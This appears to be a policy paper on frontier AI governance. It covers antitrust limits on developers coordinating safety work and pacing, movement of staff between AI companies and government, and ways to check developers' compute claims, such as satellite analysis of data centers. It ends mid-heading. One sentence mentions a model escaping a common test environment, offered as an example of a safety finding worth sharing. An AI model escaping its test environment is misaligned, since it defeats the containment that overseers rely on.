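It is less certain that the doctrine covers petitions to foreign governments. In 1971 a federal court in California refused to apply it to lobbying of rulers in the Persian Gulf, but in 1983 an appeals court held that it did cover petitions to foreign governments. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share antitrust enforcement, said in their 1995 international guidelines that they would treat foreign and American petitions alike. That policy doesn't bind private plaintiffs.

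The law on international bodies is even less settled. A developer could argue that a submission to a treaty conference is a petition to the governments attending it. A cautious developer would send the submission through the American delegation or wait for a written request from the negotiators.

The Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube* (1988) that a private standards body doesn't count as a government, even if governments usually adopt what it writes. The National Fire Protection Association, a private group, publishes an electrical code that many states and cities turn into law. In 1980 it was about to approve plastic tubing for electrical wires. Makers of steel tubing recruited 230 new members to attend its annual meeting and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastics company sued and won $3.8 million in damages before trebling.

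The steel company argued that it had only been trying to influence the governments that would adopt the code. The Court rejected this because people with a financial interest had used their votes in a private body to keep out a competitor. The company lost even though the jury had found that it hadn't broken the association's rules and had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic tubing was unsafe.

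The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could face the same problem if its founders wrote tests that open-weight models couldn't pass. Company experts would face less antitrust risk on a technical panel appointed by treaty governments, especially if they only advised and the governments decided.

### Joint acts from least to most risky

No court has ruled on these acts in an AI case, but the precedents suggest a rough order.

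| Joint act | Legal risk | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared submission to negotiators | Low | Side agreements about the companies' own conduct |
| Common method for counting compute | Fairly low | Excluding rivals, or using the method to set a private limit |
| Exchange of safety findings | Fairly low | Including details of future products |
| Exchange of training plans | High | Sending them only to an independent recipient |
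| Refusal to deal with non-signatories | Very high | A government order to refuse |
| Agreed limit on the rate of progress | Very high | A law that imposes the limit |

The companies have to talk to each other to prepare a submission, and *Noerr-Pennington* protects those talks only as far as they concern the petition. If Northgate's staff mentioned over lunch that they would hold back their next model anyway, a plaintiff could use the remark as evidence of a separate agreement.

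A counting method is an ordinary technical standard, like a common definition of fuel economy, and doesn't stop anyone from training a larger model. The antitrust risk grows if the largest companies write the method alone and choose one that smaller developers can't apply.

Sharing safety findings is also fairly easy to defend. If a developer discovers that a model can escape from a common type of test environment, it can tell its rivals enough to protect themselves without revealing when it will release its next model. Companies should leave out launch dates, prices and planned capabilities, which would help competitors more than they would improve safety.

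Training plans are different because their commercial value lies in the future. If Northgate knew that no rival would start a larger run before June, it could safely delay its own. The companies would then have slowed down together without promising to. An inspector or government agency could instead collect the plans and give the companies only the information they needed for safety.

Courts have often condemned group boycotts outright when powerful companies cut a competitor off from something it needs. Northgate and several cloud providers would therefore take a large legal risk if they agreed to deny computing power to every developer that hadn't signed their safety pledge. Any one of them could normally refuse on its own, as Anthropic did when it decided not to sell to Chinese-controlled companies.

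The antitrust risk of an agreed limit on progress depends partly on its design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to stop. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still restricts the others. The features that would make a pause reliable, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties, are also good evidence of an agreement.

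### The European and British rules

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly prohibits agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of the carmakers' other cooperation, including a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid. An agreement among AI developers on a common method for counting compute is closer to the filler neck standard, while an agreement to limit the pace of AI development resembles the conduct that led to the fines.

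Companies can defend an agreement under Article 101 if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. A pause that included nearly every leading developer would be hard to defend on the last condition.

A binding treaty could make joint action easier. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, competitors can generally agree on measures that only ensure compliance with sufficiently precise requirements in a binding international treaty. This passage is in a chapter on sustainability, so the Commission would have to confirm that it applied to AI. A numerical limit might be precise enough, but a political commitment to develop AI responsibly would be neither binding nor precise.

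Britain's Competition Act 1998 has a similar prohibition. Ministers can exclude an agreement from it to avoid a conflict with the country's international obligations, or for exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy. The proposed Manchester Compact would have to create real obligations before ministers could use the first power.

### The argument over an exemption

On September 3, 2026, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They called on all frontier developers to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the companies would negotiate jointly and outsiders could verify. They said the framework shouldn't replace government action.

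A state can shield private companies from federal antitrust law only if it clearly adopts a policy of restricting competition and actively supervises the companies. An open letter meets neither condition, so jointly negotiating a limit on progress, as proposed, would have exposed the companies to the kind of lawsuit that followed.

When Amodei published his three steps on September 12, he acknowledged that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but wouldn't have to take part in them. In 2023 Anthropic had asked only for guidance on what antitrust law already allowed. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin the work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

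Antitrust risk depends on the kind of work a developer does. OpenAI can invite evaluators into its offices and publish its safety tests without any agreement with Anthropic, but it can't safely agree with Anthropic on how fast each company will improve its models.

Speaking for himself on September 15, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an antitrust exemption and new regulations at the same time, because the regulations would protect them from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Reuters).

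Three days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the company behind xAI's models) on behalf of paying customers nationwide. They say the companies agreed to slow down and that this makes their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or asking Congress for an exemption.

The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), it describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It treats Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's decision not to wait as proof of intent. It also cites OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who confirmed that OpenAI had begun working with Anthropic and Google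 DeepMind several weeks earlier.

The weakest part of the plaintiffs' case is the evidence of an agreement. Executives praised the idea of slowing down, but none of their public statements set a limit or a date, and both Anthropic and OpenAI released new models around the same time. The companies can also argue that many of their statements were requests for government action. The talks that Lehane confirmed may matter more. The companies have a good defense if those talks concerned common tests, but the plaintiffs' case would be much stronger if the talks covered release schedules.

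Publicly offering to coordinate with competitors can create antitrust risk even if none of them accept. In 2006 the FTC settled with Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, after its chief executive used an investor call to tell the company's only rival how their price war could end. Anthropic's June offer to pause if others did is similar in form, though it was part of a public argument about safety and left the terms open.

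Congress and the administration have given the companies little encouragement. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. But in September, Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption to work together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described the companies' October request to Congress and regulators as a request for a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than Amodei's waiver for certain conversations.

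Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the *Washington Monthly*. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, dismissed the White House accord, calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and asking Congress to act (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

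The critics are right that developers don't need an exemption for much of their safety work. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, thinks existing law leaves them more room than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). But customers sued within a week of Amodei's essay, so the legal risk of coordinated pacing is real.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on November 17, collected antitrust specialists' views on whether AI companies need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long written anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited *Professional Engineers* and doubted that agencies could weigh safety against competition at all.

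### Routes to permission

Informal encouragement from a government doesn't protect companies from antitrust liability. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that said federal officials had known about and approved of their scheme to support gasoline prices. Developers therefore can't rely on Trump's signature on the White House accord to protect them if their regular meetings about safety standards turn into talks about slowing AI development.

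AI developers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The companies describe a plan in detail, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. A favorable letter would be useful for something like a shared database of safety incidents. It wouldn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing, and the department could change its mind.

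General guidance would help companies that haven't settled on a plan. The American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* reports that the agencies withdrew their old guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into new ones on February 23, 2026. In response, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for safe harbors for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* reports that in April the Justice Department's antitrust chief said he was open to "creative solutions" but would still crack down on unlawful collaboration.

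Congress has passed two statutes that reduce the antitrust risk of some joint projects. One of them, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, guarantees that courts will judge a joint research venture under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the government of the venture, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of three times as much. The act could protect developers who work together on a tool for verifying training runs. It generally doesn't cover an agreement that restricts the members' other research, so it wouldn't protect an agreement to slow AI development.

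A 2004 law extends these benefits to standards organizations that follow open and balanced procedures. It protects the organization but not the companies that take part, so it wouldn't have helped the steel company in *Allied Tube*. A body run by three developers might also struggle to show that its procedures were balanced.

The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. If the president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense, the government can help companies write a voluntary agreement to address it. The attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive method would work, and officials supervise the meetings. A company that follows the agreement has a defense against antitrust claims. In 2020 the government used this procedure to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

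This could suit a joint response to AI-enabled cyberattacks on power grids. Using it to slow AI development would require the president to decide that slower development helps national defense, and this administration mostly argues the opposite.

Congress could also write a new safe harbor. In a March Lawfare article, Felstead suggested copying the antitrust exemption for sharing information about cybersecurity threats. That would work well for sharing safety findings, but it wouldn't be enough to cover a limit on progress. In his June article, he argues that the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because companies that obey a legal requirement aren't conspiring, though he doesn't expect such a law soon.

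### The oil companies' defense

The closest precedent for an international agreement followed the 1973 oil crisis. In November 1974, oil-importing countries agreed on an International Energy Program and created the International Energy Agency (IEA) to run it. They promised to hold emergency reserves, and to reduce demand and share oil in a severe shortage. Only the oil companies knew where their cargoes were and how to redirect them, but competitors that exchanged shipping data and divided up supplies would look much like a cartel.

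Congress solved this in the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of December 1975. The protection works as follows:

1. Governments decide what the program requires.
2. Companies and officials write a voluntary agreement on how the companies will help carry it out, and the attorney general has to approve it.
3. The Justice Department and the FTC monitor the work, and the participants keep full records of their meetings.
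4. If somebody sues, a company can defend itself by proving that it followed the agreement and the required procedures. The defense fails if the company acted for the purpose of breaking antitrust law.

American permission didn't settle the matter in Europe, so the European Commission granted its own exemption in 1983.

An AI version could let developers compare methods for counting compute, coordinate inspection dates and give the secretariat their training plans. States would set the limits, and an official would attend in case a company tried to steer the conversation toward prices or release dates. The official would need enough technical knowledge to notice, because a discussion of "evaluation schedules" might really be about when to launch a model, which is harder to recognize than an oil shipment.

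The precedent is less helpful for a speed limit on AI development, because the oil companies were supposed to keep a scarce product moving during a temporary emergency, while AI developers would hold back their products, perhaps for years. Courts have also had little chance to test the defense, because in the crises of 1991, 2005, 2011 and 2022 the IEA's members released reserves instead of using the sharing system.

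Congress took thirteen months to pass the oil companies' antitrust protection after governments had agreed on the program. AI negotiators could avoid a similar gap by drafting the domestic law alongside the treaty and having every member with a frontier developer promise to pass a matching law. Otherwise, the EU could fine a company for sharing its training plans even though the treaty required it and the US permitted it.

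## Staff movement between developers and government

Treaty drafters, inspectors and officials who monitor developers' meetings all need technical knowledge. Few people outside the developers have trained a frontier model, so governments hire people who have.

Developers hire officials for their knowledge of how a government makes decisions and who makes them. Michelle Nie Duncan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says frontier companies know that the Trump administration can affect their business in many ways, from purchasing to export controls. East Money's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), a Chinese news report, also cites her view that some officials accept these jobs because they think they can shape AI governance more from inside a developer, and some because they want to be part of a historic stock listing.

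### Recent moves

The UK's AI Security Institute has recruited senior staff from developers. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI. Jade Leung worked on governance at OpenAI before joining the institute, and in September 2026 she became both the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute is drafting the standards for Burnham's proposed compact, so former developer staff will probably help write them.

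Former British ministers have taken jobs with AI developers. Rishi Sunak, who set up the institute as prime minister, became a part-time adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. Two months later, OpenAI hired George Osborne, a former chancellor, to run its work with national governments.

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US government's testing center, joined Anthropic in 2025. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead the center, then dropped him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* reported that Burns was still being onboarded when the department picked Chris Fall instead (Mitchell, 2026). Representative Ro Khanna wrote to the commerce secretary that Burns had been ousted four days into the job, and that many people blamed the administration's hostility toward his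 former employer (Khanna, 2026).

Fall, a former Energy Department official, resigned after three months (Axios, *Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). The center still had no permanent head in November (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). A government can therefore lose expertise because it distrusts a candidate's old employer, not just because it pays less.

Paul Christiano, mentioned earlier, led safety research at OpenAI, later headed AI safety at the US center, and returned to the developer side in September 2026 when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Financial News (2026) noted that the appointment fueled suspicions that AI companies recruit from government to influence regulation.

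Several White House officials have also joined developers. Dean Ball, a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, moved to OpenAI in July to lead a team on frontier AI risks and their effects on society, according to The Next Web (2026). East Money reports that Thomas Lind, who had worked on AI policy at the Office of the National Cyber Director, joined OpenAI's national security policy team. Sihao Huang, who had led the AI team at the White House science office, became Anthropic's head of frontier compute strategy, and his knowledge of both government and industry would be useful to anyone negotiating a compute threshold.

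The best available count comes from the Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), which identified more than 100 former senior Biden officials in the AI industry, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta. The Revolving Door Project is an advocacy group that wants to keep such people out of the next Democratic administration.

*Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) counts chip makers, consultants and venture capital firms as part of the AI industry, so more than half of the people it lists don't work for AI developers. It leaves out Trump officials and people who moved from companies into government. It also doesn't give the number of senior officials who took jobs in other industries, so readers can't tell whether AI companies hire an unusual share of them.

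Secondments, in which a company lends an employee to the government, are harder to count. The US Tech Force, which the Trump administration announced in December 2025, offers technologists government jobs lasting about two years. Its partner companies, including OpenAI and xAI, can nominate engineering managers for temporary posts. A manager who expects to return has a reason to stay on good terms with the company while in government.

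Less public information is available about staff moves at the EU AI Office. The Commission publishes yearly lists of the jobs it has reviewed for departing senior officials, but most technical specialists rank too low to appear on them. In the best-known European case, Cédric O, a former French digital minister, became an adviser to Mistral and lobbied for lighter rules in the AI Act. He had also bought early shares in the company for less than €200, and the French press valued them at about €23 million by the end of 2023.

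Think tanks can link developers and government indirectly. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Jason Matheny, a Biden adviser, used a little-known law to hire staff with ties to a nonprofit funded by a major Anthropic investor. Those staff later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. But Matheny left the White House in June 2022, before Anthropic had released a product, so the staff's support for those policies may reflect shared beliefs more than a favor to the company.

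### What people bring with them

A move can affect policy in four ways, and each calls for a different safeguard. Take an engineer who leaves Northgate, the invented incumbent, for a treaty secretariat and later returns to industry:

- **Knowledge carried in.** The engineer knows how developers log their training runs.
- **Outlook carried in.** The engineer sincerely thinks Northgate's way of doing things is the normal one.
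- **Hope of a future job.** The engineer avoids annoying companies that might hire them.
- **Contacts carried out.** Back at Northgate, the engineer can telephone former colleagues at the secretariat.

Expertise and bias are hard to separate. Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) examined roughly 100,000 applications for US medical research grants. Each additional permanent committee member who worked on a closely related topic made an application about 2 percent more likely to win funding, regardless of its quality. But these members were also better at telling good applications from bad ones, and this benefit slightly outweighed the bias. Grant reviewers don't usually own shares in the applicants, as former AI developer staff might in their old employers, so the balance could be worse for AI.

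Evidence is mixed on how the hope of a future job affects officials' decisions. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) studied US patent examiners who later joined law firms that had filed applications with them. The examiners granted roughly 13 to 18 percent more patents to their future employers than to other firms. They were also more generous to other firms that might have hired them, and the patents were of lower quality.

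Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) studied 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission and 284 accounting cases from 1990 to 2007. Lawyers who later left for private firms had generally pursued their cases more aggressively, which impresses future employers. However, the researchers also found some signs of leniency among lawyers in Washington.

The difference probably depends on whether a job lets people show developers their skill. A government tester who finds a dangerous flaw in Northgate's model looks skilled to every developer. But an official who grants Northgate an exemption pleases only Northgate, and outsiders may never learn whether the exemption was too generous. Exemptions and redactions therefore need a second reviewer more than test results do.

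The evidence on contacts is the strongest. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen followed lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue immediately fell by 24 percent and stayed down for years. The lobbyist's knowledge hadn't changed, so clients must have been paying partly for access. The study did not measure whether clients got the laws they wanted.

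AI companies seem to value contacts too. According to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026), OpenAI hired Jessica Schumer, a former Obama administration official and the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader, in September to oversee policy in the Northeast. It hired Caulder Harvill-Childs, who had worked for Georgia's Republican House speaker, for the Southeast.

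Government contacts can become a liability when a new administration takes office. Varnham O'Regan reported in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that Anthropic's hiring of former Biden staff had annoyed Trump officials working on AI. In February 2026, the company added Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board.

### The rules on joining and leaving

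| | Interests on joining | Limits after leaving |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Officials can't take part in matters that affect their own finances, and usually avoid cases involving a former employer for a year | Permanent ban on lobbying about specific cases they handled; senior officials can't lobby their old agency for a year |
| United Kingdom | Staff declare relevant shares, and the department can order a sale | Conditions or a wait of up to two years; former ministers normally can't lobby for two years |
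| European Union | Staff can't hold interests in companies under the institution's authority that might impair their independence | Staff report new jobs for two years, and the institution can forbid them; senior officials can't lobby it for a year on their recent work |

Section 208 of the US federal criminal code makes it a crime for an official to work on a "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. Broad policy affecting many industries doesn't count as a particular matter, but an agreement aimed at five to ten developers probably would. The government can waive the rule, as it did in 2025 for David Sacks, who advised on AI while still holding some technology investments.

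The main US rules on leaving government, in section 207, restrict former officials' contact with the government much more than their advice to a new employer. A former official can usually join a developer the next day and advise its lobbyists on whom to contact. However, for a year after leaving, anyone who worked on a treaty negotiation can't use confidential information from it to advise others about it. The law defines a treaty as an agreement that needs the Senate's consent. If the United States were negotiating a political commitment instead, an American negotiator could join a developer during the talks and use confidential information to advise it without breaking this rule, although other laws would still protect classified information.

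In October 2025, Britain abolished the committee that advised former ministers and senior officials on jobs after government, following years of complaints that it had no power to punish anyone. The prime minister's ethics adviser now handles former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission handles the most senior officials. Former ministers who seriously break the rules can now be asked to repay their severance. For a Cabinet minister this is about £17,000, which wouldn't deter someone with a large offer from an AI company.

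The time limits can also expire before an agreement is ready. Sunak left office in July 2024, so his two-year lobbying ban ended in July 2026, four months before Burnham proposed the compact. OpenAI hired Osborne nine years after he left government, so the rules didn't apply to him.

The EU's rules are formally stricter, because the Commission can block former staff from taking a job for up to two years after they leave if the job relates to their last three years of work and conflicts with the institution's interests. The rules' effect depends on how often the Commission uses this power. A treaty secretariat would need its own rules, since national rules on leaving government may not cover people who leave an international body.

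### Unsold shares

Frontier developers pay their staff partly in shares, which have become very valuable. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and is now worth about $1 trillion, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). An employee who owned 0.001 percent of the company would have shares worth about $10 million. If that person joined the government, kept the shares and helped write a rule that raised Anthropic's value by 2 percent, they would gain about $200,000, roughly a year's pay for a senior US official.

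Financial ties like these seem to affect decisions. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) examined the votes of nearly 1,400 members of US drug advisory committees between 1997 and 2011. Members with a financial tie only to the company whose drug was under review voted for it about 63 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for members without ties. Members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias. Ties weren't randomly assigned, so some members may have voted for the drug because they liked the company's science.

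Officials who join government from an AI developer can resolve the conflict of interest by selling their shares, but this can be slow. Employees of an unlisted company often need its permission to sell, or have to wait until it organizes a sale. A new official in that position would depend on the company for a favor worth millions while helping to regulate it. After a stock listing, employees commonly have to wait up to six months to sell. US rules let officials keep up to $15,000 of shares in a company involved in a specific case, but only if the shares are publicly traded.

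Selling shares to join a government can also cost far more than the lost salary. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025. Someone who sold $1 million of its shares then to join a government gave up a stake that would now be worth around $16 million, ignoring dilution from new shares. Employees who leave also usually lose their unvested shares, which they would have earned by staying. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, gave up equity to leave Anthropic and warn publicly that companies in a race cut corners (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*).

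In the United States, an official who has to sell shares can get a certificate that postpones capital gains tax if they reinvest the proceeds in government bonds or diversified funds. Other governments could copy this at little cost. The certificate doesn't replace unvested shares, and replacing them would mean paying developers' former staff millions of dollars each.

### What each remedy would cost

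Recusal works well for a test of one company's model, because the Northgate engineer can skip Northgate's case and still work on the others. It works badly for a compute threshold that affects every developer, because an engineer who still owned Northgate shares would have to miss the discussion the secretariat hired them for. If the engineer sold the shares first, they could help write general rules and would need to recuse themselves only from cases about Northgate.

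A waiting period before joining government would waste expertise. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as assumed earlier, an engineer who waited two years would arrive with knowledge from a time when the same model took 36 times as much compute. Waiting periods after government service make more sense, but a ban on working for any frontier developer would deter most applicants, since few other employers need their skills. A two-year ban on lobbying the secretariat and advising on the agreement would be narrower and would still let former staff return to building or testing models. The ban should cover political commitments as well as treaties.

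Governments could raise pay without losing expertise, but they have barely tried it. The UK institute has advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service but a fraction of what a leading developer pays. Paying 50 specialists $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, which is five times the US center's $10 million budget but only half the cost of the training run discussed earlier. Higher pay would also make a later job at a developer less tempting, though it could never match the value of an early employee's shares.

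Hiring from several rival companies would help broaden a secretariat's outlook. An engineer from Openfield, Northgate's smaller rival, would notice if a colleague treated Northgate's logging system as the only possible one. Former employees of Chinese developers would broaden it even more, but security agencies on both sides would make them hard to hire. Rival companies can still share an interest in a high threshold, so a secretariat also needs academics and evaluators who have never worked for a developer.

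The inspectorate for the Chemical Weapons Convention normally limits its staff to seven years of service, which keeps their knowledge current but means that nearly everyone has to think about their next employer. An AI secretariat could use short contracts for engineers, whose knowledge goes out of date quickly, and permanent posts for the people who decide on exemptions, because the hope of a future job could do the most damage there.

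## Checking what developers say against other sources

People who have worked for a developer know which of its claims to doubt, but a government still needs evidence to test those claims. It can legally require the developer to provide some of this evidence and collect some without asking the developer. Outsiders can usually estimate a data center's power to within a factor of 1.4, but they are much worse at working out what the developer uses the data center for.

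### Legal demands

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce its demands for information from developers of general-purpose models and fine developers that give incomplete or misleading answers. Northgate, the hypothetical incumbent with $50 billion in revenue, could be fined up to $1.5 billion. If the answers aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can request access to source code.

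But the Commission can demand only what it needs to judge compliance with the AI Act, so it couldn't use this power to find out how long a treaty inspection would interrupt Northgate's business. It can share confidential answers with foreign regulators only under an agreement that protects confidentiality, and a rival state is unlikely to have one.

California's SB 53 relies on reports from developers, who must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. A false statement about catastrophic risk can cost a large developer up to $1 million, which is 0.002 percent of Northgate's revenue. The law lists what developers must report but doesn't give officials a general right to ask technical questions.

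President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act to require reports on training runs above 10^26 operations and on large computing clusters, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Members of Congress have put forward three proposals for a regulator that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). Such a regulator could withhold approval until a developer answered its questions, so slow answers would hold up the developer's own model. One of the three, the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

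### Chip sales, accounts and electricity

Chip sales limit how much computing anyone can do. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates in its *Publications* that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026. But sales don't show what buyers do with the chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its computing without a know-your-customer rule or something similar.

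Some outside estimates are based on figures that the developer itself disclosed. OpenAI disclosed the total power capacity of its data centers, and Epoch AI converted this to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. The conversion relies on Nvidia's sales mix over time, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If OpenAI had overstated its power capacity by a fifth, the chip estimate would also be a fifth too high, so the estimate can't be used to check OpenAI's honesty.

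Financial accounts are harder to fake once a company has sold shares to the public, because misleading investors is illegal, but they show little detail. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI. At the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, that would buy 5 billion chip-hours. The training run in the worked example would use about 1% of them, so a forbidden run of that size could go unnoticed in the total.

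Cloud providers' records are more precise. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that providers could verify how much compute a customer used without disclosing proprietary details. This would work well for Openfield, Northgate's smaller rival, if it rents its chips, but less well for Google, which owns its data centers. Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic, one of their cloud customers, so they have a financial reason to protect it.

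Grid records can miss a huge data center that generates its own power. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in the Memphis area, the world's largest AI data center, has about 1.3 gigawatts of generating capacity. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* reports that both sites run mainly on their own gas power and batteries, and that only Colossus 1 has grid power.

### Estimating chips from satellite images

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, show how far an analyst can get without any access to a site. Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centers. The estimate, with some details from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, goes like this:

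1. **Cooling.** The analysts measured the cooling units on the roofs. Four buildings had enough to support about 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Similar buildings in another zone had so few that they probably didn't hold powerful AI chips.
2. **Activity.** Colored "ghosts" around some fans showed that they were moving, and there was water vapor above a cooling tower at one building and cars parked outside another. Three of the four buildings appeared to be running.
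3. **Occupancy.** About 76 percent of the racks in the wider district were reportedly in use. Applying that rate left about 170 megawatts in the three running buildings.
4. **Chips.** Huawei's estimated sales, with a four-month lag for installation, suggested about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones.
5. **Conversion.** A 910C performs about as well as 0.76 of an H100, so the site had the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

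Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing capacity as Horinger. Even at the top of its range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's estimated capacity, so it seems safe to conclude that China's site is far behind.

The same estimate would be a poor check on a treaty declaration. If Huawei declared 60,000 H100-equivalents but had 110,000, both numbers would fall inside the estimate's range. The undeclared 50,000 could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months. Huawei's own chip count would show which number was right, but the analysts had to estimate that count.

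Satellite analysis also misses sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious external fans, but a single one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal which company is using it. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect tracking chips from the factory to be more reliable than searching for secret data centers.

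### How accurate outsiders have been

Epoch's model was most accurate for a Google data center in Omaha. It calculated that the site's seven cooling towers provided 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. The model was also nearly perfect in one other case where the true figure was known. Where Epoch had only a less direct figure for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of it. But Epoch had adjusted the model using the same data, so it may be less accurate for new sites.

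Epoch also made a large mistake about Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. It confused one kind of cooler with another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. An engineer from the site could easily have corrected the error.

Outsiders can also catch a company exaggerating. In January 2026 Musk claimed that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, but Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images suggested it had only 350 megawatts of cooling. Epoch AI put Colossus 2's computing equipment at 239 megawatts that month. Musk had a reason to give a high figure, since it could impress customers and investors. Under a treaty cap he would have a reason to give inspectors a low one, so inspectors should compare a company's declaration with what it tells investors and the local officials who issue its permits.

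Estimates of training compute have been worse. Epoch AI's *Estimation* says that counting operations from a model's design and data is better than working from its hardware, which usually means guessing utilization. Developers of closed models often publish neither. In early 2025 the business professor Ethan Mollick described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a 10^26 FLOP model. Anthropic told him that it wasn't and that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a note quoted by Willison (2025). At $2 per chip-hour and 40 percent utilization, $30 million buys about 2×10^25 FLOP, so Mollick's figure was perhaps five times too high. Anthropic's December disclosure showed that outsiders had also overestimated the compute used to train its later models.

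Two corrections from one company don't prove that outsiders always overestimate. A developer has more reason to correct an estimate that puts it above a legal threshold than one that leaves it safely below, so the errors that become public may be a biased sample.

Outsiders can best check a developer's claims when they can repeat the measurements themselves. Epoch AI retested models released from 2023 to 2025 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found that most developers' reported scores were close to its own. Companies may be more careful with claims that anyone can check. Government institutes can repeat tests of more dangerous abilities, but only on the models that developers give them.

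### Questioning rivals separately

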